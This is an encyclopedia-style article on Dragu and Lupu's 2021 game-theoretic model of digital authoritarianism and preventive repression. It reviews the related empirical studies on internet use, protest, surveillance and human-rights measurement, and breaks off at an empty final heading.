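# Dragu and Lupu's "Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights" (2021)

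## The debate over technology and dictatorship before 2021

"Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights" (2021) is an article in *International Organization* by the political scientists Tiberiu Dragu of New York University and Yonatan Lupu of George Washington University. It is about digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology by authoritarian governments to monitor, censor and control people. Dragu and Lupu use "digital technology" to mean communication technology in general, including the systems and devices that people use to store, send and retrieve information. They model an authoritarian government and an opposition group using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the model, better technology makes it easier for the group to organize and for the government to stop it from organizing. They conclude that better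 technology always leads the government to do more to stop opponents in advance and makes it more likely to succeed, though its overall risk of falling may go up or down.

### Optimists, pessimists and the Arab Spring

The debate dates from the 1990s, when the first optimists expected the internet to loosen authoritarian control over information. Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford University, gave the hopeful side its best-known label in a 2010 essay called "Liberation Technology". The optimists' reasoning starts from a coordination problem. Someone who dislikes the government does not know how many neighbors agree, and joining a crowd of twenty is far more dangerous than joining a crowd of twenty thousand. Phones and social media make it easier to find out how many others agree. In *From the web to the streets*, Kris Ruijgrok (2017) described four ways internet use can feed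 protest under authoritarian rule. It makes communication easier for the opposition, changes people's attitudes to the government, reduces their uncertainty about a coming protest, and spreads dramatic videos and images. Ruijgrok used the Tunisian revolution of 2010–2011 as an illustration.

Pessimists such as the writer Evgeny Morozov, in *The Net Delusion*, replied that the same tools help the state. The police can locate people through the same phones that spread calls to protest. Officials can read and filter messages and block the sites that carry them. They can also benefit from leaving the internet partly open, by distracting the public with entertainment or by recruiting popular bloggers, some of whom Morozov calls "simply too useful to get rid of", to promote the regime.

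Optimists and pessimists both drew on the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010. By early 2012 the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen had lost power. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) count them among the world's longest-ruling dictators and credit social media with helping citizens organize against them. Pessimists looked at what governments did afterwards. According to press reports that Frantz and colleagues cite, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government in Egypt later put software on dissidents' phones that let it read their email, track their movements and see their contacts, and used the information to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

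Even the hopeful part of Egypt's story is hard to interpret. In *Challenging Information Scarcity*, Ruijgrok (2018) accepts that the internet played some part in bringing people onto the streets, but argues that it had very little to do with whether Egypt became a democracy. That depended on the army's refusal to use violence against the protesters, foreign pressure and the later coup. Egypt's history can therefore support either side of the debate, depending on whether the account ends in February 2011 or continues to 2019.

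### Connected cities and connected countries

Case studies had not settled the debate, and statistical studies across many countries produced contradictory answers. Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, asked which autocracies adopted and expanded the internet, and found a pattern that fitted the pessimists' view. In *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies*, Weidmann and Rød (2019) compared 1,564 cities in 61 countries between 2005 and 2012, using yearly and weekly observations of each city. Protest was less likely to break out where internet traffic was higher, which they attribute to autocratic governments' strong hold over internet infrastructure and content. But once a protest had begun, the internet helped to sustain it and made it more likely to spread elsewhere, as the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) notes in a review of the book.

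Ruijgrok compared whole countries from 1990 to 2013 and found the opposite effect, with more internet use predicting more protests. For each country and year, Ruijgrok related the share of the population that had used the internet in the past twelve months to the number of anti-government demonstrations reported in the *New York Times*. In the main test, which covered 574 country-years under authoritarian rule, each additional percentage point of internet use multiplied the expected number of protests by an estimated 1.071, so ten points would roughly double the number. Adjusting for the Arab Spring cut the multiplier to 1.032, or about 37 percent more protests for ten points, so those uprisings account for much of the effect but not all of it. The effect was no longer statistically significant with a different protest database, which covers Africa and parts of Latin America and the Caribbean.

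Kuznetsova and Tolbert (2023), in *Modelling temporal dynamics*, point to differences in measures, units, countries and years to explain why Weidmann and Rød's findings disagree with Ruijgrok's. Weidmann and Rød counted internet addresses in a location, which measures a city's connected equipment but not how many people go online. A café whose single connection serves a hundred customers barely registers in this count. Ruijgrok counted users, but only for the country as a whole. Both findings could be true. Protests might become more common nationally as millions of people get their first phones, while fewer break out in the best-connected cities than elsewhere because the authorities can watch those cities most closely.

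### Repression that leaves few traces

Protest counts are also poor evidence of what governments did to keep protests from starting. Dragu and Lupu urged scholars to study these efforts, and they distinguish repression by its timing. Governments use preventive repression to stop opponents from organizing. For example, when a blacklisted petitioner books a bus, train or plane ticket to Beijing, China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system, alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. Governments use reactive repression against dissent that has already mobilized, as when Chinese forces killed hundreds of demonstrators in the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. An arrest can be preventive or reactive, depending on whether police make it before or after a march.

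Governments were stopping opposition groups from organizing long before computers. Dragu and Lupu mention Fouché's secret police under Napoleon, Metternich's political police in the Habsburg empire, and the Stroessner regime's practice of "nipping in the bud" any activist group in Paraguay. Successful prevention is hard to study because it leaves so little to count. Suppose that ten groups begin to organize in each of two countries. In one, the police break up two groups early, eight reach the streets, and soldiers fire on four. In the other, the police break up nine groups early and soldiers fire on the one that remains. A researcher who counts shootings will find four in the first country and one in the second, and may well conclude that the second government is milder. The newspaper-based count that Ruijgrok used includes only gatherings of at least 100 people, so it would leave out a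 dozen organizers whom the police disperse in a private flat.

The two kinds of repression also tend to violate different rights. Physical integrity rights protect people from state violence such as killing, torture and disappearance. Soldiers who fire into a crowd violate these rights, but an officer who reads a dissident's email instead intrudes on her privacy and may frighten her out of speaking. A country's record on physical integrity can therefore improve while its government watches and censors more. Dragu and Lupu later used this possibility to reinterpret the recorded decline in violent abuses.

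### Measuring repression directly

By 2020 some researchers had begun to measure digital control directly. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright studied whether digital tools helped dictators withstand protest, which had become a greater threat to their rule. Protests brought down 16 percent of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000 and 23 percent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, while the share removed by coups dropped from about a third to about 9 percent. The researchers built an index from experts' yearly ratings of governments on six practices, including monitoring social media, filtering the internet and shutting it down. They followed changes within each dictatorship from 2001 to 2017, using the previous year's rating so that the repression came before the protest.

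Frantz and colleagues found that a one-unit rise in the digital repression index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the probability of protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percent, against a baseline of 58 percent. They also found that torture and political killing increased alongside digital repression. They argue that governments can use surveillance to identify whom to seize, which makes violence easier to target. It was less clear whether any of this kept rulers in office, since a given regime's risk of collapse barely changed when it increased its digital repression.

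These are associations, and their causes are hard to isolate. After Cambodia's disputed election of 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, shut internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force against protesters, so it is unclear which measure reduced the protests. Using the previous year's rating does not solve this problem either, because a government that foresees trouble will tighten its controls beforehand, which would make prevention look less effective than it is.

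Xu Xu's study of China, *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, which appeared online in 2020, came closer to isolating a cause. It starts from the premise that a dictator cannot tell committed opponents from the mildly discontented, because people hide their opinions when honesty is dangerous. He therefore buys off the mildly discontented with welfare and public services that reach everybody. Once surveillance lets the police find the committed opponents, arresting them costs less than buying off the discontented.

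Xu tested this on about 2,860 Chinese counties, using the fact that the Golden Shield Project reached them at different times. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in counties that received the system with the change over the same years in counties that had not, to remove the effect of nationwide trends. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they largely had before the system arrived. In the first phase, which built population databases and tools for tracking identity cards, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 11.6 percent more in counties with completed systems. A second method, which accounts for each county's past spending, gave an estimate of 3.6 percent. Xu treats the two estimates as upper and lower bounds.

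The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, in waves completed between 2008 and 2012. Political arrests there nearly doubled relative to other counties, though from a low base. The average was 0.13 prisoners per county per year, and the cameras added about 0.1. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, though Xu stresses that it was not cut outright. The shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so a shift of money to security cannot explain all of it. The camera counties also fell behind in hospital beds and farm output.

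This is the strongest evidence in the four studies that surveillance changed what officials did, though it comes from a single country and from security budgets that also pay for ordinary policing. The arrest counts are also hard to interpret. By 2017, arrests in the camera counties had converged with those elsewhere. Local governments may have already locked up most dissidents, or citizens may have learned to hide, and in neither case would fewer arrests have meant more freedom. Xu's data could not distinguish between these explanations.

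### A contest of expectations

Xu studied how surveillance helps the police at a given level of internet use, and so left out how the internet helps organizers. Ruijgrok related internet access to protest, as did Weidmann and Rød, but neither work modeled how each side adjusts to the other. Yet a group decides how openly to organize partly by guessing how closely the police will watch, and police surveillance depends partly on what the police expect the group to attempt.

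Game theorists study such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. In this example, a government can watch lightly or heavily, and a group can organize quietly or openly. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists the government's first.

| | Group organizes quietly | Group organizes openly |
|---|---|---|
| Government watches lightly | 7, 3 | 2, 6 |
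| Government watches heavily | 8, 2 | 6, 1 |

Light surveillance and open organizing cannot last, because the government gains by switching to heavy surveillance (6 instead of 2). The group then does better by organizing quietly (2 instead of 1). At that point neither side gains by changing alone, since the government would drop from 8 to 7 by relaxing surveillance and the group would drop from 2 to 1 by organizing openly. Heavy surveillance and quiet organizing is the only equilibrium. The group would much prefer the 6 it gets when it organizes openly under light surveillance, but a visitor might mistake the country's calm for contentment.

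Dragu and Lupu note that several scholars, including Rød and Weidmann in 2015, had already described two effects of technology. It makes it easier for the opposition to organize dissent (the mobilization effect) and for the government to use preventive repression (the preventive control effect). They also note that Andrew Little had modeled in 2016 how communication technology helps protesters coordinate. Jan Pierskalla's 2010 model dealt with a later stage, in which an opposition that has already organized moves first and the government reacts. Dragu and Lupu found no earlier model that combined both effects in one strategic contest over prevention.

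## The 2021 model and its results

In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu combine the mobilization effect and the preventive control effect in a single game between the government and an opposition group. Each makes one choice without seeing the other's. The government chooses r, its effort at preventive repression. The group chooses p, its effort at organizing protests, strikes, riots and similar activities. Neither controls t, the level of digital technology.

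### Payoffs and costs

The government falls only if two things happen. The group must first escape prevention, and then it must win. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the group before it can pose a challenge, and it rises with r. G(p) is the chance that a group which has escaped brings the government down, and it rises with p. The probability of downfall is therefore

[1 − S(r)] × G(p)

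If the police stop 40 percent of groups and half of those that escape succeed, the probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Keeping power is worth 1 to the government and losing it is worth 0, while the group gets 1 if the government falls and 0 if it survives. Each side also pays for its effort, which gives these expected payoffs:

Government: 1 − [1 − S(r)]G(p) − Cg(r, t)

Opposition: [1 − S(r)]G(p) − Co(p, t)

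Cg is the cost of repression, including the pay of the security agents who carry it out, and Co is the cost of organizing. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the previous one and is no more effective. The only role of technology in the model is to affect these costs. A rise in t lowers the cost of additional effort for both sides, but doesn't change what a given amount of surveillance or organizing achieves.

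The government represses more when it expects more dissent, because it gains little by stopping a group that would have failed anyway. The group organizes less when it expects more repression, because its effort is wasted if the police break it up first. Economists would call the two actions strategic complements for the government and strategic substitutes for the group. On a graph, the government's best choice slopes upward and the group's slopes downward, so the lines can cross only once. Proposition 1 is that the game has a single Nash equilibrium in which neither side chooses at random. The remaining results describe how that equilibrium changes as technology improves.

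### Why repression always rises

According to Proposition 2, the equilibrium level of preventive repression always increases with t. Dragu and Lupu attribute this to a direct effect, because a higher t makes repression easier, and a strategic effect, because it also makes organizing easier and the government increases prevention in anticipation.

Within the model, better technology never reduces repression. Suppose it did. Organizing would then be easier and safer for the group, so it would organize more. But a government that faces more dissent and has cheaper tools would repress more, which contradicts the supposition.

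Since S rises with r, and r rises with t, the government becomes more likely to stop the group early as t increases, which is Proposition 3. Dragu and Lupu infer that, other things equal, groups such as Solidarity in communist Poland, or the April 6 Youth Movement that planned the first mass protests against Hosni Mubarak in Egypt, are less likely to emerge at higher levels of technology.

Technology can raise or lower the group's own effort, because here the direct and strategic effects conflict. Easier organizing encourages the group to do more, but the prospect of heavier repression discourages it, which is the chilling effect. The second part of Proposition 2 gives a formula for which effect is larger. The group's effort falls if technology makes repression enough easier for the government, and the government's repression responds strongly enough, to outweigh the group's gains from easier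 organizing.

The probability of downfall depends on the group's chance of escaping and its chance of winning if it escapes. If the group's effort falls, both chances fall, so the government is certainly safer. If effort rises, the group is less likely to escape but more likely to win if it does, so the government's risk may rise or fall, depending on which change is larger.

### A worked example

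Dragu and Lupu illustrate this with the simplest functions that fit their assumptions. They set S(r) = r and G(p) = p, so each effort level equals its probability, with costs of r²/2t and p²/2t.

One more unit of repression now lowers the probability of downfall by p and costs r/t. The government adds repression until the two are equal, at r = tp. By the same reasoning the group chooses p = t(1 − r). Solving the two equations together gives

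r = t²/(1 + t²)

p = t/(1 + t²)

Probability of downfall = p(1 − r) = t/(1 + t²)²

| Technology level t | Repression r | Organizing effort p | Probability of downfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Repression rises with each row of the table, while the risk of downfall rises slightly and then falls sharply. This pattern would support the optimists at the early stage, but the pessimists after that.

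The first and last rows also illustrate Dragu and Lupu's warning about evidence. In both rows, a group that has escaped prevention has a 40 percent chance of winning, so a researcher who studied only groups that had already mobilized would conclude that technology made no difference. But the government's overall risk fell from 32 percent to 8 percent, entirely because prevention stopped more groups before they could mobilize.

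Dragu and Lupu make a slip in discussing this example. The probability of downfall peaks at t = 1/√3, or about 0.58, and they call this a "technological turning point" beyond which the chilling effect leads the group to reduce its effort. But the slope of their own formula for p is (1 − t²)/(1 + t²)², which stays positive until t = 1, and the general condition in Proposition 2 also implies that effort declines only when t > 1. The slope of the probability of downfall, which the online appendix derives correctly, is (1 − 3t²)/(1 + t²)³, which turns negative at t = 1/√3. Between the two points, the group's effort rises from 0.43 to 0.50 while the probability of downfall falls from 0.325 to 0.25, because the growing chance that the group is stopped early outweighs its extra effort.

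None of the propositions depends on the slip, but it affects how to read the model. If dissidents are visibly trying harder than before, that does not mean technology still favors them.

The rise and fall in the government's risk is also less general than the rise in repression. Dragu and Lupu prove that repression increases for every set of functions that meets their assumptions. They say only that the effect on downfall is "likely" to change direction, and they demonstrate this with their example. In that example, enough effort makes prevention almost certain. If the police could never stop more than a fifth of groups, however hard they tried, easier organizing could keep raising the government's risk.

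### Technology that helps only one side

Some tools may help only the opposition or only the government. Dragu and Lupu suggest that WhatsApp might make organizing easier while adding little to what the government can already do by monitoring or shutting down the network. Facial recognition helps the police watch an opposition group but does little for the group.

One side may also learn faster than the other. Dragu and Lupu (2022), in a summary for general readers titled *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, write that Mubarak's government was not particularly effective at digital surveillance and censorship, and that Sisi's government learned from this. They warn against judging a technology by activists' early successes with it, since governments can be slow to adopt a tool and then put huge resources into it.

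Dragu and Lupu therefore solve two more versions of the game. In the mobilization effect game, technology lowers only the group's costs. The group organizes more, and the government represses more in response. The government also becomes more likely to stop the group early (Proposition 5). In the preventive control effect game, technology lowers only the government's costs. The government again represses more and is more likely to stop the group early, but the group organizes less (Proposition 7), and the probability of the government's downfall always decreases (Proposition 8).

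Preventive repression rises in all three games, including the one in which only the opposition gains a new tool. In the worked example, it rises by the same amount in the two games in which only one side gains a tool, where r = t/(1 + t). An observer who saw only that surveillance had increased could not tell which side the technology had helped.

The probability of downfall is t/(1 + t)² when technology helps only the opposition and 1/(1 + t)² when it helps only the government.

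| Technology level t | Helps both sides | Helps only the opposition | Helps only the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The three games coincide at t = 1, where the costs are identical, so the last two rows show what happens when each kind of technology improves from the same starting point. Technology that helps only the opposition lowers the risk of downfall slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22, because the government reacts so strongly. More surprisingly, the government falls less often when technology helps both sides (0.08) than when it helps the government alone (0.11). When technology helps both sides, the government expects more dissent and raises repression to 0.8 instead of 0.67, which more than offsets the opposition's greater effort.

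The government is still worse off when only the opposition's technology improves, because it spends more on prevention. When that technology improves from 1 to 2, the government's payoff drops from about 0.63 to 0.56, despite the lower risk. Under Proposition 6, its payoff always falls in this game, and under Proposition 8, it always rises when technology helps only the government. When technology helps both, the government gains if the group's effort falls (Proposition 4). If the group's effort rises, the government gains only if its savings on repression exceed the harm from stronger opposition. Dragu and Lupu use these payoffs to predict which technologies autocrats would block.

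### Can the opposition hide?

The results depend on what the model leaves out. Most importantly, it leaves out anything a group can do to avoid being stopped. The chance of prevention, S(r), depends only on the government's effort, and a group can only work harder at winning once it has escaped. Real organizers use encrypted messages, meet in person and keep their plans within a small circle. If improving technology helps them do this better, more repression need not mean more successful prevention. Suppose that the police raise their effort from 0.5 to 0.6, but new tools for hiding let a third of the groups they would have caught escape. The police then stop 40 percent of groups instead of 50 percent, contrary to Proposition 3.

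In *Surveillance of Repression*, Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2022) model an opposition that can plan a protest in public, plan it in secret or not plan one at all. Planning in secret is harder, but the government is less likely to block a protest it does not expect. The government blocks protest whenever it considers one likely enough, so the protests that occur under a highly preventive government tend to be surprises. A group facing better surveillance may therefore change how it organizes instead of giving up.

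Proposition 2 is more robust, but it also assumes that technological progress never makes prevention more expensive. Strong encryption could make it more expensive by closing off conversations that the police used to overhear. In the worked example, if a new messaging service at t = 1 cuts the cost of organizing by a sixth but doubles the cost of repression, the government's best level of repression falls from 0.5 to about 0.38, and its risk of downfall rises from 0.25 to 0.47. Whether repression "always" rises therefore depends partly on whether digital tools, taken together, have made dissidents easier or harder to watch. Evidence from the Golden Shield Project suggests that they have made dissidents easier to watch, at least in China.

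### One opposition, many citizens

Dragu and Lupu treat the opposition as a single actor with a single level of effort, although in reality thousands of people decide separately whether to protest. Dragu and Lupu build on Andrew Little's work on this problem by assuming that technology makes coordination easier.

Little's (2015) *Communication Technology and Protest* supports part of that assumption. In it, citizens face two coordination problems. They do not know how many others would join a protest, or when, where and how those others will protest. In Little's basic model, the burden of protesting is greater the further a citizen's tactics are from everyone else's, as when she goes to the wrong square. Better information reduces the expected mismatch, so it almost always lowers this burden and makes protest more likely. This result is close to what Dragu and Lupu assume.

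Information about grievances, by contrast, has an ambiguous effect on protest, because people who can criticize the government more freely may learn that it is either less or more popular than they thought. Little uses this distinction to explain why Chinese censors tolerated much criticism of the government while removing calls for collective action. Dragu and Lupu reduce both problems to one falling cost, which rules out the possibility that better communication discourages protest even when repression does not increase. In Little's basic model, however, the government takes no action.

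### Who moves first

The assumption that both sides choose at the same time may also seem unrealistic, since governments often build surveillance systems years before a particular group forms. In their appendix, Dragu and Lupu prove that the equilibrium stays the same if the government moves first and the group then sees a noisy signal of how much repression the government chose. The signal is the true level plus random error, which can be as small as one likes but not zero. The result also holds if the group moves first and the government sees the noisy signal.

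In equilibrium, the group already knows what the government will choose, so it attributes a surprising signal to error and does not change its plans. The government therefore cannot deter the group by repressing more than expected, and it chooses the same level of repression as it would if the group saw nothing. The argument follows a result by Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, that even slight noise removes the advantage of moving first.

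The proof covers only equilibria in which neither side chooses at random. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result depends on this restriction. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium with random choices, and when the noise is small, that equilibrium's outcome is close to what would happen if the second player saw the first move perfectly.

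The results could be very different if the group saw the government's repression before acting. In the worked example at t = 1, a government whose repression was perfectly visible would raise it from 0.5 to 0.67 to deter the group. The group would cut its effort from 0.5 to 0.33, and the probability of downfall would be 0.11 instead of 0.25. Repression would still increase with technology, and the risk of downfall would still rise and then fall, so the example's main pattern does not depend on who moves first. But a model in which both sides choose simultaneously cannot represent deliberate displays of force, such as posting soldiers in public places on the anniversary of Tiananmen. Dragu and Lupu suggest this as a subject for later work.

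### After prevention fails

The model also leaves out reactive repression, such as arresting protesters or shooting at them. Once a group escapes prevention, its chance of success depends only on the effort it has already made. Dragu and Lupu defend this focus on prevention by arguing that it is an authoritarian government's first line of defense and has already failed by the time large protests begin. But a government that can easily disperse a crowd has less need to stop it from forming, so how much prevention it chooses depends on how easily it could repress protests later.

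Andirin and colleagues model both stages. They find that a government relies more on prevention when suppressing a protest would do it more harm, for example because foreign governments would punish it. The foreign response differed between their two cases from Zimbabwe. In March 2011 the authorities mobilized riot police and arrested organizers before a planned march, which never took place, and the United States expressed concern. In August 2018 soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election, and the United States imposed new sanctions. A government that noticed this difference would have a reason to shift from shooting protesters to arresting organizers, even if its technology had not changed.

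## What the authors inferred about rights, security agents and censorship

### Fewer killings, more surveillance

Dragu and Lupu base their main conclusion about human rights on the difference between preventive and reactive repression. A government that stops opposition groups early has fewer protests to suppress violently, so better technology could reduce killings while surveillance and censorship increase. "If no protester is shot because there are no protests," they write, society must decide whether the international effort to protect human rights has succeeded or failed.

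The worked example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose soldiers fire on half of the groups that escape prevention. At a technology level of 0.5, 80 of every 100 groups escape and soldiers fire on 40. At a level of 2, only 20 escape and soldiers fire on 10. The government's preventive effort quadruples and shootings fall by three-quarters, although the soldiers are as willing to shoot as before.

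Dragu and Lupu suggest that this may partly explain a recorded decline in violent abuses. In their 2022 essay, they mention two other possible causes: wider acceptance of norms against torture and killing, and laws that prohibit these abuses. All three could have contributed.

### How large was the decline?

Much of the evidence for a decline comes from the political scientist Christopher Fariss. The standard indicators of physical integrity had shown almost no change in 35 years. Researchers produced them by scoring the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that these reports hid a real improvement because monitors had become stricter. They looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse. For example, the State Department's section on torture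 in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001. One widely used index recorded "frequent" torture in both years, but the second score was based on far more information.

To correct for this, Fariss combined 13 indicators covering 1949 to 2010. Eight came from the annual reports. The other five recorded whether a country had experienced extreme violence in a given year, such as genocide or political executions, and their compilers update them as new evidence appears. Fariss treated a country's true respect for physical integrity as an unknown quantity, θ, and estimated it from all the indicators together. For an indicator based on the reports, the probability that a country scores k or lower in year t is

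F(αₜₖ − βθ)

F is a standard S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability, β measures how closely the indicator follows θ, and αₜₖ is the threshold for that score. The thresholds for the eight report-based indicators can change from year to year, while those for the five event-based indicators stay fixed. If reports become harsher but extreme events do not become more common, the model attributes the difference to stricter reporting.

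Fariss's estimates of average respect for physical integrity barely changed over time when every threshold was held constant. When the report-based thresholds could move, the estimates fell until the late 1970s and then rose, and the model fitted the data better.

The result depends heavily on the extreme events. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) replaced all the data on lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and found the same improving trend. When they let all the indicators have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Fariss defended the finding in a 2019 article. The dispute matters for Dragu and Lupu's explanation because phone surveillance and censorship could plausibly reduce shootings at demonstrations but are a less plausible cause of a decline in genocide.

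The improvement began in the late 1970s, long before most governments could monitor people digitally, and Fariss's average includes democracies, while the model is about authoritarian governments. Digital prevention could therefore explain at most part of the later improvement. Fariss also excluded censorship from his definition of repression, so his scores cannot show whether censorship replaced violence.

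Our World in Data's (2022) version of Fariss's scores ends in 2019, and more recent data are less encouraging. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) found freedom of expression declining in 44 countries in 2025 and the use of torture against political opponents substantially worsening in 33. These counts include countries other than established dictatorships. V-Dem classed 44 countries as becoming more autocratic, and Democracy Without Borders notes that 28 of them were democracies when their decline began.

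The Political Terror Scale scores the annual reports from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. For 2024, 37 of 198 countries and territories scored 4 or 5 based on the State Department's reports, as did 35 of 153 based on Amnesty's. Comparing these figures with scores from the 1980s would raise the problem that Fariss identified.

V-Dem's figures suggest that violence and censorship are now growing together in many places, as Frantz and colleagues found for digital repression in dictatorships. This shows that more prevention need not bring less violence, but it does not refute Dragu and Lupu, who expect less violence only if other things stay equal. Current measures may also miss the change Dragu and Lupu describe. *University of Rhode Island-based report sheds light on human rights abuses worldwide* (2024) gives the example of police who identify a peaceful protester on a security camera and arrest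 them at home after the protest.

A count of killings combines how many groups mobilize with how often soldiers shoot at those that do, and a proper test would separate these two quantities. If prevention explains the decline, fewer groups should mobilize, especially where surveillance has improved most. If norms or laws explain it, soldiers should shoot less often at the groups that still mobilize. The model shows that prevention is a logically possible explanation, but it does not include killings, and Dragu and Lupu did not estimate either quantity.

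### Egypt and China

Dragu and Lupu's 2022 essay illustrates the argument with two countries. Under Sisi, Egypt has had extensive internet surveillance and no protest movement like that of 2011, and Dragu and Lupu suggest that prevention "may be part of the reason why". Fear of violence is another possible reason. Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in August 2013, when Sisi was defense minister, and people who remember this may stay home regardless of how well the police read their messages.

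Dragu and Lupu use China as their example of a government that may have avoided another Tiananmen by preventing mass mobilization. They describe most protests there as small and short-lived, with dozens or a few hundred people making demands of local officials rather than seeking regime change. This pattern fits their model, but it would also fit a country where most people had local grievances and no wish to overthrow the government. Surveillance makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, because people who are afraid to criticize the national leadership may complain only about local officials.

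### Which technologies would an autocrat allow?

China's government also controls which digital services its citizens can use. Dragu and Lupu use the payoffs in Propositions 4, 6 and 8 to predict that a government with this power would block a tool that only made organizing easier and allow one that only made prevention easier. It would allow a tool that did both only if the tool left the government better off overall. Early in the war in Ukraine, Russia limited access to Twitter and Facebook. Dragu and Lupu think its likely aims included keeping out foreign news and stopping Russians from coordinating protests.

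The size of the expected improvement can also matter. In the worked example, when technology helps both sides, a government with technology at level 0.5 has a payoff of 0.64. An improvement to 0.75 would reduce the payoff to 0.61, but an improvement to 2 would increase it to 0.76. A ruler who considered only the next small improvement would block the technology, while one who expected rapid progress might welcome it.

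Dragu and Lupu expect governments to stay in power longer if they can choose which technologies to let in. Such governments can admit tools of control and keep out tools for organizing. In the game where technology helps only the government, better technology always lowers the government's risk of downfall. Dragu and Lupu cite work suggesting that China and Russia have a well-developed ability to select technologies this way.

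This conclusion is weaker than it looks because it compares a selective government with its own past, not with a government that lets everything in. In the worked example, at a technology level of 2, the selective government has a slightly higher payoff (0.78 instead of 0.76) because it spends less on repression, but it is more likely to fall. A ruler's preference for a technology is therefore an imperfect guide to whether the technology will keep him in power, although Dragu and Lupu suggest that researchers could use such preferences as a guide.

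### Two dictator's dilemmas

Blocking technologies that opponents can use also holds back economic growth, which a dictator may need to keep the public's support. Scholars call this a dictator's dilemma. They use the same name for a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe described, in which a dictator who punishes criticism cannot tell loyalty from fear. In 1988, Augusto Pinochet held a referendum in Chile on extending his rule, confident that he would win, but he lost.

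A technology would ease both dilemmas if it helped the economy and let the government hear complaints while keeping the people who complained from organizing. Dragu and Lupu argue that older technologies could not do this. Landline telephones were good for business, but listening to everyone's calls would have cost too much. Radio and television were easier to control, but tightly censored stations revealed little about what the public thought. Internet services can store messages centrally in a form that software can search, so a government can read complaints in bulk and delete only the posts that might help people organize. Dragu and Lupu suggest that China's government may have eased both dilemmas in this way, "at least for a time".

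The information a ruler gains this way may be poor. The chilling effect that keeps opponents from organizing also gives them a reason to hide their opinions, and people who know the police can search their messages may complain only about safe subjects. In the model, the government already knows how strong the opposition is and has nothing to learn from criticism, so the model cannot show how serious this problem is.

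### Laws and the people who enforce them

The same model can represent legal limits on repression. Technology makes prevention easier, while constitutions and treaties may discourage it, for example by exposing officials to punishment. Dragu and Lupu therefore reverse the result of the game in which technology helps only the government, and infer that effective legal limits would reduce preventive repression and increase dissent. They note that this agrees with earlier research on international human rights law, and suggest that international efforts to protect rights may become more important as technology improves.

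Suppose a law doubles the cost of prevention in the worked example, where the technology level starts at 1. Preventive repression falls from 0.5 to 0.33, the opposition's effort rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the government's risk of downfall rises from 0.25 to 0.44. The share of groups that escape prevention rises from a half to two-thirds. A law that restrained only surveillance could therefore be followed by more killings if soldiers remained as willing to shoot.

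A ruler whose risk of losing power rises this much has a strong reason to ignore the law. Dragu and Polborn (2013) accept that rulers are unlikely to respect human rights law when it threatens their power, but point out that rulers cannot repress people alone. They rely on agents such as officials, police officers and soldiers, and the willingness of these agents to obey illegal orders influences whether a law has any effect.

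The 2021 article mentions only in one sentence that rulers must pay these agents and bear losses when they disobey. Dragu and Przeworski examine such losses in more detail in *Preventive Repression* (2018). They model a ruler and a security agency that prevents opponents from organizing, and consider two ways the agency can enrich itself. It can use its political influence to take a larger share of the ruler's gains from power, which they call "politics", or make money in ways that leave the ruler's share untouched, which they call "corruption".

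Dragu and Przeworski find that the ruler and the agency are both better off, and the ruler is more likely to survive, when politics is the agency's only option than when it can choose between politics and corruption. They conclude that opportunities for corruption distort the agency's incentives to prevent threats. For instance, a security chief who is busy extorting businesses may pay less attention to the opposition, while one who lives off a share of the ruler's income has a direct interest in keeping the ruler in office.

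Agents can also refuse orders. In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* (2018), Dragu and Lupu studied what happens when dissent is strong enough to threaten the regime. Each agent's decision then depends on what they expect the others to do, so officers with the same pay and consciences can obey in one case and refuse in another. Suppose that a crackdown needs 60 of 100 officers to succeed. If each officer expects 80 colleagues to obey, obeying is safer, because the regime will probably survive and punish anyone who refused. Refusing is safer if each expects only 30 to obey, since the regime will probably fall and its successors may prosecute anyone who fired.

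A leader who expects officers to disobey is less likely to order repression. Dragu and Lupu call this the "logic of expectations" and distinguish it from restraint through punishment or moral norms. They find that it can restrain leaders most in regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features, and suggest it may help explain why legal rules could be especially effective there. Each officer might learn from a law which orders the others are likely to refuse.

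This restraint matters most after prevention has failed. A ruler who stops opponents early never has to find out, as Mubarak did in 2011, whether the army would fire on a crowd. Better prevention can therefore weaken the restraint even if the ruler replaces no soldiers.

### Replacing agents with machines

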